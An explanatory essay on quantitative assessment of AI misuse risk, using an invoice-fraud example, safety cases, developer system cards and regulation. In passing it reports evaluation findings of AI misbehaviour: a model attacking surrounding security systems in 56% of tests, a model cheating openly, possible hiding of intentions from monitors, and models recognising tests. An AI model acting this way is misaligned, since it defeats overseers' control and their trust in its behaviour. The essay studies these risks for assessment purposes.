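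Multiplying estimates avoids these problems, but the result depends on whether the factors vary independently. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3, so each has a mean of 2. If they are independent, the mean of their product is 2 × 2 = 4. If they always take the same value, their product is equally likely to be 1 or 9, so its mean is 5. With five such factors, the mean is 32 if they are independent and 122 if they always take the same value.

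In the fraud example, an AI that makes fraud more successful would probably also attract more fraudsters. Suppose there are either 1,000 or 1,400 fraudsters, and their success rate is either 2% or 4%. The averages are still 1,200 fraudsters and 3%.

| Fraudsters | Success rate | Harm per year | Probability if independent | Probability if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | $30 million | 25% | 50% |
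| 1,000 | 4% | $60 million | 25% | 0% |
| 1,400 | 2% | $42 million | 25% | 0% |
| 1,400 | 4% | $84 million | 25% | 50% |
| Mean | | | $54 million | $57 million |

The mean hardly changes, but the probability of the worst outcome doubles. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this link between the number of attackers and an attacker's chance of success.

Attackers can also create a dependence by choosing their targets. Suppose half of all companies fall for 5% of fraud attempts and the other half for 1%. The average is 3%, but fraudsters who did some research would attack only the first half and succeed 5% of the time. Expected harm would then rise from $54 million to $90 million. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object to using conventional engineering methods for terrorism partly because terrorists can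 research their options, which a failing pump cannot do.

Accounting for every dependence quickly becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to use few factors. Estimating the correlations also adds more uncertain numbers to the model, which in some cases may make it worse.

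Murray and colleagues mention two ways of representing dependence between factors. If the assessors know the cause, such as an attacker's skill, they can add it to the model as a separate factor that affects several steps. If they don't, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that makes factors vary together without changing the range of any one. The SaferAI team left copulas out of its cyber models for simplicity. A copula also requires an estimate of how closely the factors move together, which is hard to make without knowing why they do.

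### One testing failure that affects every step

Under-elicitation is a particularly important common cause, because testers who fail to bring out a model's full ability on one task have probably failed on others too. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the model completes each in 20% of tests. The assessors think there is a 25% chance that the tests were too weak and that the real success rate is 60% for every step.

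| How the assessors treat weak testing | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.8% |
| Adjust each step separately, to an average of 30% | 2.7% |
| Treat it as one cause affecting all three steps | 6.0% |

The total is 75% × 0.8% + 25% × 21.6%, or 6%. Nine-tenths of it comes from the case where the tests were too weak. Adjusting each step separately gives less than half the right answer, because it assumes that the tests could be too weak for one step and strong enough for the next. If the chance of weak testing were 50% instead of 25%, the total would be 11.2%.

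Under-elicitation, where tests fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, can affect every scenario that relies on those tests, so adding more scenarios doesn't average it out. Murray and colleagues call it a "massive common cause of underestimation" and expect its estimated probability to matter more than any other number in the calculation. Their own models assume that the evaluation results are accurate. Estimating this probability therefore seems a better use of time than refining the individual steps.

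### Counting a factor twice or not at all

A base rate often already includes the effects of factors that assessors then add separately, so they count those effects twice. In the earlier fraud calculation, the success rate fell from 3% to 1.5% when half of all companies phoned the supplier before paying into a new account. That calculation is correct only if no company phoned before. If 20% of companies already did, the 3% would include the effect of their calls, and the rate among the other companies would be 3.75%. With half of all companies phoning, the overall rate would then be about 1.9% and the harm about $34 million, instead of 1.5% and $27 million.

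Expert estimates can also lead assessors to count the same factor twice. An expert who estimates how many criminals will use a model may already have left out those the safeguards will stop. If the assessors then reduce the number again for the same safeguards, they will underestimate the risk. Steps in an attack can overlap as well. If an expert's estimate for "spreading to other machines" allows for the chance that the company notices, a separate step for "avoiding detection" counts that chance again. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that would fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. Assessors can also ask experts which safeguards and defences their estimates already include.

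The opposite error is to give a factor no weight because nobody has measured it. Leaving a factor out of a product is the same as multiplying by 1. Assuming that factors are independent similarly sets every correlation between them to zero. In a weighted score, leaving out a criterion also increases the influence of the others. If assessors drop a criterion weighted at 40% because it has no data, then rescale the remaining weights to total 100%, a criterion weighted at 30% rises to 50% without anyone deciding that it should count for more.

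Even a wide range, such as "between 1 and 5 times as many attempts", is usually better than an omission that reviewers can't see.

### Multiplying cautious values

Assessors who are unsure of several factors may use a cautious value for each, which can greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose a calculation multiplies five independent factors, each with a 5% chance of exceeding three times its median. Each factor has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so it also has a 5% chance of falling below a third of its median.

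An assessor who uses this high value for every factor gets 3⁵ = 243 times the median result. The value that the product really has a 5% chance of exceeding is much lower, because the factors are unlikely to be high at the same time. The spreads of independent factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so five equal spreads add up to √5 times one of them, not five times:

3^√5 ≈ 11.7

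The product's real 95th percentile is therefore about 11.7 times its median. The product has about a 1 in 8,500 chance of exceeding 243 times the median.

Using the median for every factor causes the opposite error. A few very high outcomes pull the mean of the product up to about three times its median, so multiplying the five medians would understate the expected harm by a factor of about three.

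The gap between 11.7 and 243 shrinks if the factors move together:

| Correlation between each pair of factors (on the logarithmic scale) | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7 |
| 0.2 | 27 |
| 0.5 | about 70 |
| 1 | 243 |

Multiplying the high values is correct only if all five factors are perfectly correlated. Even a correlation of 0.2, which experts could easily overlook, more than doubles the 95th percentile.

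The same arithmetic applies to fixed safety margins. If assessors apply a tenfold margin to each of five factors, the combined margin is 100,000. If each margin on its own gives 95% confidence and the factors are independent, a combined margin of about 170 would be enough for 95% confidence overall.

Overestimating risk can be unsafe because it can distort comparisons between scenarios. If assessors multiply every uncertain factor by three as a safety margin, the total margin is 27-fold for a scenario with three such factors and 243-fold for one with five. The second would look nine times as dangerous merely because the assessors described it in more detail, so they might protect people against the wrong threat. It is better to estimate each factor as accurately as possible, combine the full distributions, and apply caution once, when comparing the result with a limit.

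### Ranges and sensitivity analysis

If assessors can't defend a distribution, they can give each factor a range and calculate the lowest and highest possible result. Wisakanto and colleagues liken their bands to an established method of this kind, probability bounds analysis. Multiplying the lows together and the highs together requires no assumption about dependence, so the true value must lie between the two results if every range is right. But the range quickly becomes too wide to be useful as factors are added. If each of five factors could be between a third of its best estimate and three times that estimate, the product could be between 1/243 and 243 times the central estimate.

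A sensitivity analysis shows which ranges matter. Jackson and colleagues note that an error in a factor may matter less if the result hardly changes when that factor varies across its whole range. Murray and colleagues suggest using the analysis to find the factor whose uncertainty contributes most to the upper end of the risk, then gathering more evidence on that factor.

Assessors who vary only one factor at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the success rate in the fraud example could range from 2% to 4%, and the number of attempts per fraudster from 20 to 45. The developer's limit is $100 million, and we assume for now that the listed routes are the only ones.

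| Factor that the assessors vary | Harm per year |
|---|---|
| Success rate only | $36 million to $72 million |
| Attempts only | $36 million to $81 million |
| Both | $24 million to $108 million |

The two factors together can push the harm over the limit, though neither can alone. The analysis also can't test a route that the assessors left out of the model, because that route has no range to vary.

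### Comparing several models

Assessors can also build several models of the same risk with different structures. One might follow the steps of an attack, while another starts from past losses. Jackson and colleagues compare this to climate science and the study of epidemics, where researchers combine forecasts from several models. They use Bayesian model averaging to weight each model by how well it predicts. This is a third meaning of "weight", closer to the weights that experts earn than to a trade-off between criteria.

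Nobody can weight models of catastrophic AI risk by their accuracy yet, because there are no outcomes to compare the predictions with. Equal weights are possible, but an average can hide disagreement between the models. If one model estimates $40 million of harm and another $180 million, the average of $110 million matches neither estimate. Finding the assumption that causes the difference would be more useful.

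According to Jackson and colleagues, models that produce different totals may still rank the same measure as most helpful, and that ranking can matter more for a decision than an accurate total. Suppose both fraud models rank phone checks above email filters and staff training. The developer could recommend phone checks without knowing which total was right. The developer would still need to know the total to decide whether to release the AI model, since $40 million is within the limit and $180 million isn't.

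Agreement between risk models should increase confidence only if the models could have disagreed. Two models that use the same benchmark will both underestimate the risk if the testers didn't bring out the AI's full ability. Two teams that consult the same experts will share those experts' mistakes. An assessor who wants an independent check would do better to change the source of evidence than the type of diagram.

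### Break-even values and the fraud decision

Assessors can also calculate a factor's break-even value, the point at which the decision would change, as in the earlier example of the hostile share.

In the fraud example, the modelled losses are $54 million and the limit is $100 million, so the break-even value for coverage (the share of losses that the modelled routes account for) is 54%. The assessors' range of 40% to 80% includes values above and below 54%, so they can't yet tell whether the release is acceptable.

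They could look more closely at past cases. Suppose they find that the listed routes caused 70% of reported losses, and believe that victims report only half of what they lose. Overall coverage is then above 54% as long as the listed routes caused more than 38% of the unreported losses. Fraud investigators may find that share easier to judge than overall coverage. But past cases leave out any new kinds of fraud that the model makes possible.

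If the evidence doesn't narrow the range, the answer depends on how the developer applies the limit. Suppose every value between 40% and 80% is equally likely. Then there is a 35% chance that coverage is below 54%, which would put the harm over the limit. The expected harm is about $94 million, so a developer who applies the limit only to expected harm could release the model. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the limit has to plan for 42% coverage, which means $129 million of harm, and couldn't release the model without further safeguards.

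How effective the safeguards must be depends on which routes they affect. A measure that reduced every kind of fraud equally, perhaps by checking users' identities, would have to prevent about 22% of the harm to bring the total from $129 million down to the $100 million limit. A measure that affected only the listed routes would have to prevent more than half of the harm they cause. At 42% coverage, the unlisted routes cause about $75 million of harm, so harm from the listed routes would have to fall from about $54 million to $25 million. If phone checks halved it to $27 million, the total would still be slightly over the limit.

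A break-even value holds only while the other numbers stay the same. If the harm from the listed routes could be either $30 million or $84 million, as in the example where the number of fraudsters and their success rate rise together, the break-even coverage is either 30% or 84%. Both lie outside the assessors' range of 40% to 80%, so the release would be acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second, wherever coverage falls in that range. The assessors should therefore find out whether AI is attracting more fraudsters and making them more successful before they spend more time on coverage.

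### Whose harm counts, and how much caution

Choosing whether the developer should aim to stay within the limit on average or with 95% confidence is a value judgement about how much caution is right, and better evidence can't settle it. The $100 million limit is also a value judgement, as is the decision to apply it to all fraud that criminals commit with the model rather than only to the fraud the model adds.

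The UK guide assigns these tasks to different roles. Subject experts should advise on how well each option performs, using objective evidence as far as possible and without expressing preferences. "Decision stakeholders" supply the preferences but shouldn't judge performance. One person may take both roles. For an AI release, cybersecurity experts would estimate how many frauds succeed, and somebody accountable for the decision would choose the limit and the level of confidence. If the developer fills both roles, it also decides how much risk to impose on fraud victims, who have no part in the decision.

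Mixing the roles can make caution accumulate unnoticed. Suppose an expert believes there will be 1,200 fraudsters but says 2,000 to be safe. The assessors add a margin because experts can be wrong, and the developer then applies its 95% rule to the result. Nobody can tell how cautious the final figure is, as with the five threefold margins. If the expert instead gives 1,200 as a best guess and 2,000 as a high value, the people responsible for deciding how cautious to be can make that choice.

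Decision-makers may also value some losses more than others. A $50,000 fraud could bankrupt a small firm, but a bank could easily absorb it. Suppose small firms bear 60% of the $54 million, and the decision-makers count each dollar that a small firm loses as two. The weighted harm is then $86.4 million. This is a legitimate use of a trade-off weight, because the decision-makers apply it after estimating the harm, and it doesn't change the number of frauds. They would also have to set the limit in weighted dollars so that it is in the same unit as the harm.

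Assessors can't completely separate the two kinds of judgement, because they decide what counts as harm before they estimate anything. SaferAI measured the harm from cyberattacks in dollars. If ransomware shut down a hospital and a patient died, the calculation would include the ransom and the cost of repairs but not the death.

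## How developers and regulators reach an overall judgement

Developers rarely publish a calculation like the one for invoice fraud. When they release a model, they publish a system card that reports the test results and usually gives an overall verdict in words, such as "low risk". That verdict covers the unmeasured factors too, even if the card hardly mentions them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes the usual procedure. A developer first lists the capabilities that would be too dangerous without safeguards, then tests whether a new model has any of them. Experts interpret the results using their judgement and knowledge of the context. If the model has a listed capability, some developers' policies prescribe a set of safeguards, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.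 Under the first kind of policy, the developer decides before the model exists which safeguards will be enough, so the decision reflects the attackers and uses it expected at the time.

### Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, gives a separate verdict for each kind of risk:

- Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2).
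- The model is far from being able to replace Anthropic's own researchers.
- The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, is "low".
- Anthropic sees no sign that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. It has also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards.

The biological verdict relies largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it in the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of comparison a relative capability assessment. The developer doesn't have to estimate the number of attackers or the damage again, but any mistake in the earlier verdict carries over. The comparison also assumes that everything the tests didn't measure has stayed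 the same.

The cost of using the model, for example, has fallen. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5.5 audited and fixed 200,000 lines of code in under three hours. Its predecessor, Opus 5, took more than 20 hours and processed 2.5 times as much text. Criminals could use similar savings to make more attempts. If they made twice as many, expected harm would double even if the two models scored identically on every test of dangerous capabilities.

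The CB-2 verdict also depends on what prevents people from making novel weapons. Anthropic argues that the model's weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce human experts, which is reassuring only if a lack of experts is the main obstacle. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected to the same reasoning in an earlier model's card. The threshold used to cover any significant help to attackers, but now covers only help that replaces world-leading specialists. A model that helped in some other way, perhaps by managing a large project, would no longer count. The narrower threshold is probably easier to test, but a test can't show that Anthropic has picked the right obstacle. The summary doesn't say how likely Anthropic is to have picked the wrong one.

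Anthropic restricted the release, instead of adjusting a risk estimate, to allow for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. It chose a "temporarily wider safety margin", which means that its filters also block some legitimate requests. The summary doesn't give the size of the margin. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8 and plans to give verified professionals broader access. Restricting the release resembles the last step of the nuclear procedure, in which an operator narrows a proposal because the risk model doesn't cover fires. The safeguards are important because, when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without them, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

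For misalignment, the card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, before Opus 5.5. The report divides its argument into numbered claims, for instance that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. To address missing pathways, Anthropic claims that "threat modeling is sufficient" (Claim 7) instead of adding a leak term. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

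*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review, reports that Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 4.8, an earlier model, "very low", compared with "low" for Opus 5.5. The review argues that the card was in some places more reassuring than the evidence justified. It questions whether the tests measured what they were meant to, and points out that the AI judges grading the model were very similar to it. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

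In the Opus 5.5 summary, only the verdict on AI research has a numerical threshold, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development work caused by AI. Anthropic's measures don't show that AI has caused such a doubling.

### OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

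1. Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them.
2. Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Astra solved every task in a benchmark on exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of these flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In a separate expert-led assessment, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file.

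The document describes how severe harm could come from attackers who use Astra or from unauthorised actions by Astra itself. It concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, adds that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table lists the main factors that the two documents mention but tests can't settle.

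| Factor | How OpenAI responds to it | Figure or limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to misuse Astra | Training to refuse, filters, stricter rules for accounts that look risky | Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests |
| Jailbreaks nobody has found | More red-teaming and a team on call around the clock | None |
| Unauthorised actions by Astra | Training, and monitoring that can stop a task | No attempts to break out in one set of tests |
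| Astra hiding its intentions from the monitors | Further research | A limit in words: the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning |
| Legitimate security work that the safeguards block | Early access for selected testers, then for more defenders | None |

Neither document estimates how many people will attack, how often they'll succeed or how much damage they'll do. They also don't state how much remaining risk would be too much.

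Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is hard to turn into an overall judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the same requests, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time with Sol and 59% of the time with Astra. The filters and account checks should stop many of these attempts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its jailbreak test results don't represent ordinary use. The real success rate could therefore be far lower, but the documents don't estimate it.

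The Hugging Face incident inspired the tests of unauthorised actions. OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left them a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The text of *Path to Astra* doesn't state the number of tests, which readers need to apply the 3/n bound. After 100 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

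OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, one unmeasured factor is whether those safeguards are switched on everywhere the model runs.

The limit on hidden intentions is the closest either document comes to a bound. It relies on the finding that Astra doesn't seem able to hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text. It therefore limits the kind of task Astra could carry out undetected, but not the damage, because a task as harmful as deleting an important database may take very little reasoning.

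### Treating a threshold as reached

On August 7, three weeks before *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A developer makes a precautionary classification when it treats a model as having a dangerous capability because it can't rule that capability out. For cybersecurity, further testing soon replaced the precautionary classification with a finding that Astra did have Critical capabilities.

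OpenAI's classification of Astra as "High" in biology is still precautionary. This level covers models that can give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it compared Astra with experts on four tests of related knowledge.

| Test | Threshold, based on expert scores | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
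|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column contains a small bounding analysis. Astra refused some questions, and nobody knows whether it could have answered them, but OpenAI assumes it would have answered them all correctly. On the third test, which has 60 questions, this assumption raises the number of correct answers from 38 to 54 and moves Astra above the threshold. SecureBio, which also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

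The bound covers only one kind of under-elicitation, refusals. The card describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Three of the four scores exceed the thresholds, but this doesn't prove that Astra would help a novice in a laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made no clear difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

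Precaution makes sense when unnecessary safeguards cost much less than missing ones. Suppose safeguards would cost $10 million a year, including the legitimate work they block, and would prevent $500 million of expected harm if the model had the capability. They would be worth having if the chance that the model has the capability were above 2%. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify such a threshold. Taken literally, it would apply to almost every model, since no test can completely exclude a capability. Developers must therefore have some threshold for ruling out a capability, but *Path to Astra* doesn't state it.

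OpenAI did not apply the same precaution to the Critical level in biology, which covers help for experts with highly dangerous new threats. Astra scored well below the threshold on three of the four current tests. On the fourth, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell package genetic material, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls its approach to the thresholds preliminary, and it based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, a panel not much larger than SaferAI's. OpenAI may well be right that Astra isn't Critical, but its conclusion is an argument from inability, and the scores are lower bounds on what the model can do.

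A precautionary label also becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI thinks that Astra may have reached the limit of what two of the tests in the table can measure. If so, every later model will also be labelled High, and the label won't show which are more dangerous.

### Unmeasured factors as assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. It starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model won't cause unacceptable harm", and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence or by an explicit assumption.

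*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer pays red-teamers to get past the safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. It then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would deter people from misusing the assistant. The result supports the claim that the remaining risk is low.

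In a simplified version with invented numbers, 100 people try to carry out a certain attack each year. They succeed 1% of the time on their own and 5% of the time with the assistant's full help. Red-teamers need about 40 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer assumes that 10% of attackers would put in that much work. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1.4 a year, compared with 1 without the assistant and 5 if it had no safeguards. If 30% of attackers were that persistent, the expected number would be 2.2. The assistant would then add 1.2 successful attacks a year instead of 0.4, even with the same red-teaming result of 40 hours.

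A safety case lists "at most 10% of attackers will spend 40 hours" as a separate assumption, which an expert on terrorism could dispute without knowing anything about AI. If a system card only reported the 40 hours, readers might not notice how much depends on attackers' patience. The developer can also state what percentage would make the main claim false. If it accepts at most one extra attack a year, the claim fails once more than 25% of attackers will spend 40 hours.

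A safety case can still leave out a route to harm that nobody thought of. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk models, because safety cases don't aim to cover all scenarios or estimate likelihood and severity. They recommend using a risk model's results as evidence in the safety case. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues does this for one kind of misuse.

### Ten claims at 95%

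The more claims an argument needs, the less likely it is that all of them are true. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and the assessors are 95% confident in each, their confidence in all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

To be 95% confident in all ten, they would need about 99.5% confidence in each. Few of the claims discussed so far come close to that.

The figure of 60% confidence in all ten claims assumes that the claims are independent. If they could only be false together, for example because they all relied on the same test, the figure would be 95%. If no two could be false at the same time, it would be 50%. Assessors who don't know how the claims are related can therefore only say that their confidence in all ten should be between 50% and 95%.

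*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to put numbers on confidence, but say that trying to do so can improve the argument. Their method concentrates on "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and they propose a way to decide which to investigate first. They had a panel of language models estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims, so that others can repeat the procedure. This makes the estimates more transparent, but the models may make the same mistakes as each other, as with SaferAI's simulated experts.

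The chance of serious harm from a false claim is lower than the chance that a claim is false, because not every false claim leads to harm. If there is a 40% chance that at least one claim is false, and a false claim would lead to serious harm one time in 100, the chance of serious harm from this source is 0.4%. That could be acceptable for invoice fraud but not for an epidemic.

Developers can also support one claim with several separate arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, gives four reasons for its claim that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". They include experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. Each reason alone would only make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together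 they could justify the stronger wording, but only if they don't share a weakness. If models can recognise tests, the results for both the new model and its predecessors may be misleading.

### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models and asks developers to assess each serious risk using several kinds of work:

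- gathering information that isn't specific to the model, for example from research, incident databases, market analyses, forecasts and interviews;
- evaluating the model;
- modelling how the risk could lead to harm, using at least state-of-the-art methods;
- estimating the probability and severity of the harm, also using at least state-of-the-art methods;
- monitoring the model after release.

When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they also have to include a safety margin, which should allow for under-elicitation, attackers getting around safeguards, and later improvements in the model's capabilities.

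Under the Code, developers are therefore expected to consider much of what evaluations leave out, but they can decide how. They choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code doesn't fix the size of the margin. An estimate can be a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate". Jackson and colleagues report that experts disagree about what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, so a regulator would find it hard to show that a one-word estimate falls short of it.

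California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure and doesn't prescribe an assessment method. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and check that their safeguards are adequate. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

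SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The invoice fraud example wouldn't count, because its $54 million of harm comes from more than 1,000 separate frauds. The law therefore focuses on rare, extreme events, which have the fewest past cases. It sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material".

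The law also addresses marginal risk. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model of this general kind. Developers therefore can't dismiss the information their model provides merely because a competitor's model already provides it. This partly addresses the problem of successive releases that each add only a little risk.

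Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The estimates would have to be in the same units as the limits, which raises the question of whether developers should express these judgements in numbers at all.

### Numbers or words

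The main argument for numbers is that others can compare and correct them. Anthropic calls its misalignment risk "low", while OpenAI says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A reader can't tell from these phrases which model is more dangerous, or whether either risk is within a given limit. Jackson and colleagues note that purely qualitative scenarios also make it hard to choose between safeguards. If OpenAI had put the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack using Astra at below 1% a year, critics could have asked which assumptions led to that figure.

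The main argument against quantifying risk is false precision. Human experts and language models gave SaferAI estimates of added risk that differed in places by more than a factor of ten. An average of such estimates would look like a measurement, and decision-makers might trust it more than a carefully argued judgement. A number can also leave out useful reasoning. For example, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and a score for bad behaviour would have hidden that. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, accept that it isn't always feasible or appropriate.

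Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that a judgement in words still requires a guess, because a developer who decides that the risk is small enough to release a model has implicitly placed it below some limit. A range such as 0.01% to 1% shows how uncertain the developer is, which the word "low" doesn't.

The best objection to relying on a single figure for catastrophic risk is that nobody will be able to correct it, because a year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the annual risk was 1% or 0.01%. This objection is serious, but it applies much less to the parts of the calculation. A developer can predict how many accounts it will close for attempted attacks, or how long a new jailbreak will keep working, and find out within months whether it was right. The case for using numbers seems clearly stronger for these parts.

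Other industries rely less on probability estimates for the worst outcomes. In the five that Touzet and colleagues examined, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer similar guarantees because they don't understand well enough how their models work internally. Probabilities therefore matter more for AI, even though the evidence for them is weaker.

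Developers could also keep their verbal judgements and state the probability range each term stands for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely" and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards work, which gives a 0.4% chance that misalignment occurs and the safeguards fail. Another might read the same words as 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%. Both could agree with the report, even though the second reader's estimate of the risk is about six times the first's.

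## Checking the completed assessment after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can compare each estimated factor with what happens. Comparing only the total harm is a weak test, because errors in factors that are multiplied together can cancel out. In the fraud calculation, the assessors predicted $54 million of harm from 1,200 fraudsters making 30 attempts each. If there were really 600 fraudsters making 60 attempts each, the total would be the same, but closing 100 of their accounts would prevent twice as much fraud as the assessors expected.

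### An assumption register

The workshop participants whose views Jackson and colleagues report wanted assessors to keep a record of the assumptions behind each factor, with the evidence for them and how confident the assessors are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly recommends stating what an attack requires and how skilled the different attackers are. Such a register is more useful if the assessors also write down, before the release, what would contradict each assumption and what should prompt a review. An entry for the fraud example might look like this:

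| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Factor | Attempts per fraudster |
| Value | 30 a year (range 20 to 45) |
| Source | The assessors' estimate, starting from 20 a year without AI |
| Confidence | Low, because nobody has counted attempts by people who use the model |
| Contradicted if | Accounts closed for invoice fraud average more than four attempts a month |
| Review if | The model becomes able to send emails itself |

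Four attempts a month is 48 a year, just above the range. The busiest fraudsters are probably the easiest to catch, so closed accounts may average more attempts than fraudsters in general. Setting the test in advance is still useful, because assessors who decide what counts as a contradiction only after seeing the data can explain away almost any result.

Other entries could draw on threat reports, incident databases, studies of who uses the model, and logs of how attackers use it. Jackson and colleagues point out that tracking assumptions depends partly on who has access to this information and the authority to act on it.

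### When nobody reports an incident

Suppose an assessment predicts 12 incidents a year, and three months after the release nobody has reported one. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is:

P(no reported incidents) = e^(−λ × t × d)

Here λ is the predicted number of incidents per year, t is the time in years, d is the share of incidents that people detect and report, and e is about 2.718. If people detect and report every incident, the chance of no reports is e⁻³, or about 5%, so the absence of reports is fairly strong evidence that the prediction of 12 a year was too high. If they detect and report only one in five, the chance is e⁻⁰·⁶, or about 55%, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence.

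The table compares this estimate with an alternative estimate of 2 incidents a year. The figures in the last column apply if the assessors initially thought both estimates were equally likely to be right.

| Share of incidents detected | Chance of silence if there are 12 a year | Chance of silence if there are 2 a year | Chance that 12 is right, after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 61% | 8% |
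| One in five | 55% | 90% | 38% |

If one in five incidents is detected, 15 months without a report would be as surprising as three months without one under full detection. By then the developer may well have replaced the model.

The real detection rate can be far below one in five. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of American consumer organisation. At that rate, the chance of three months without a report would be 87%. The surveys behind the 4.8% figure date from 2005 to 2017 and cover consumers, so it is only a rough guide to how often companies report invoice fraud.

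A lack of reported incidents is also less informative if incidents cluster or take time to surface. If the 12 incidents came from three criminal campaigns with four victims each, the chance of a quarter without a campaign would be 47%, even with full detection. If every incident took two months to surface, only those from the first month would be known after three months, and the chance of no reports would be 37%.

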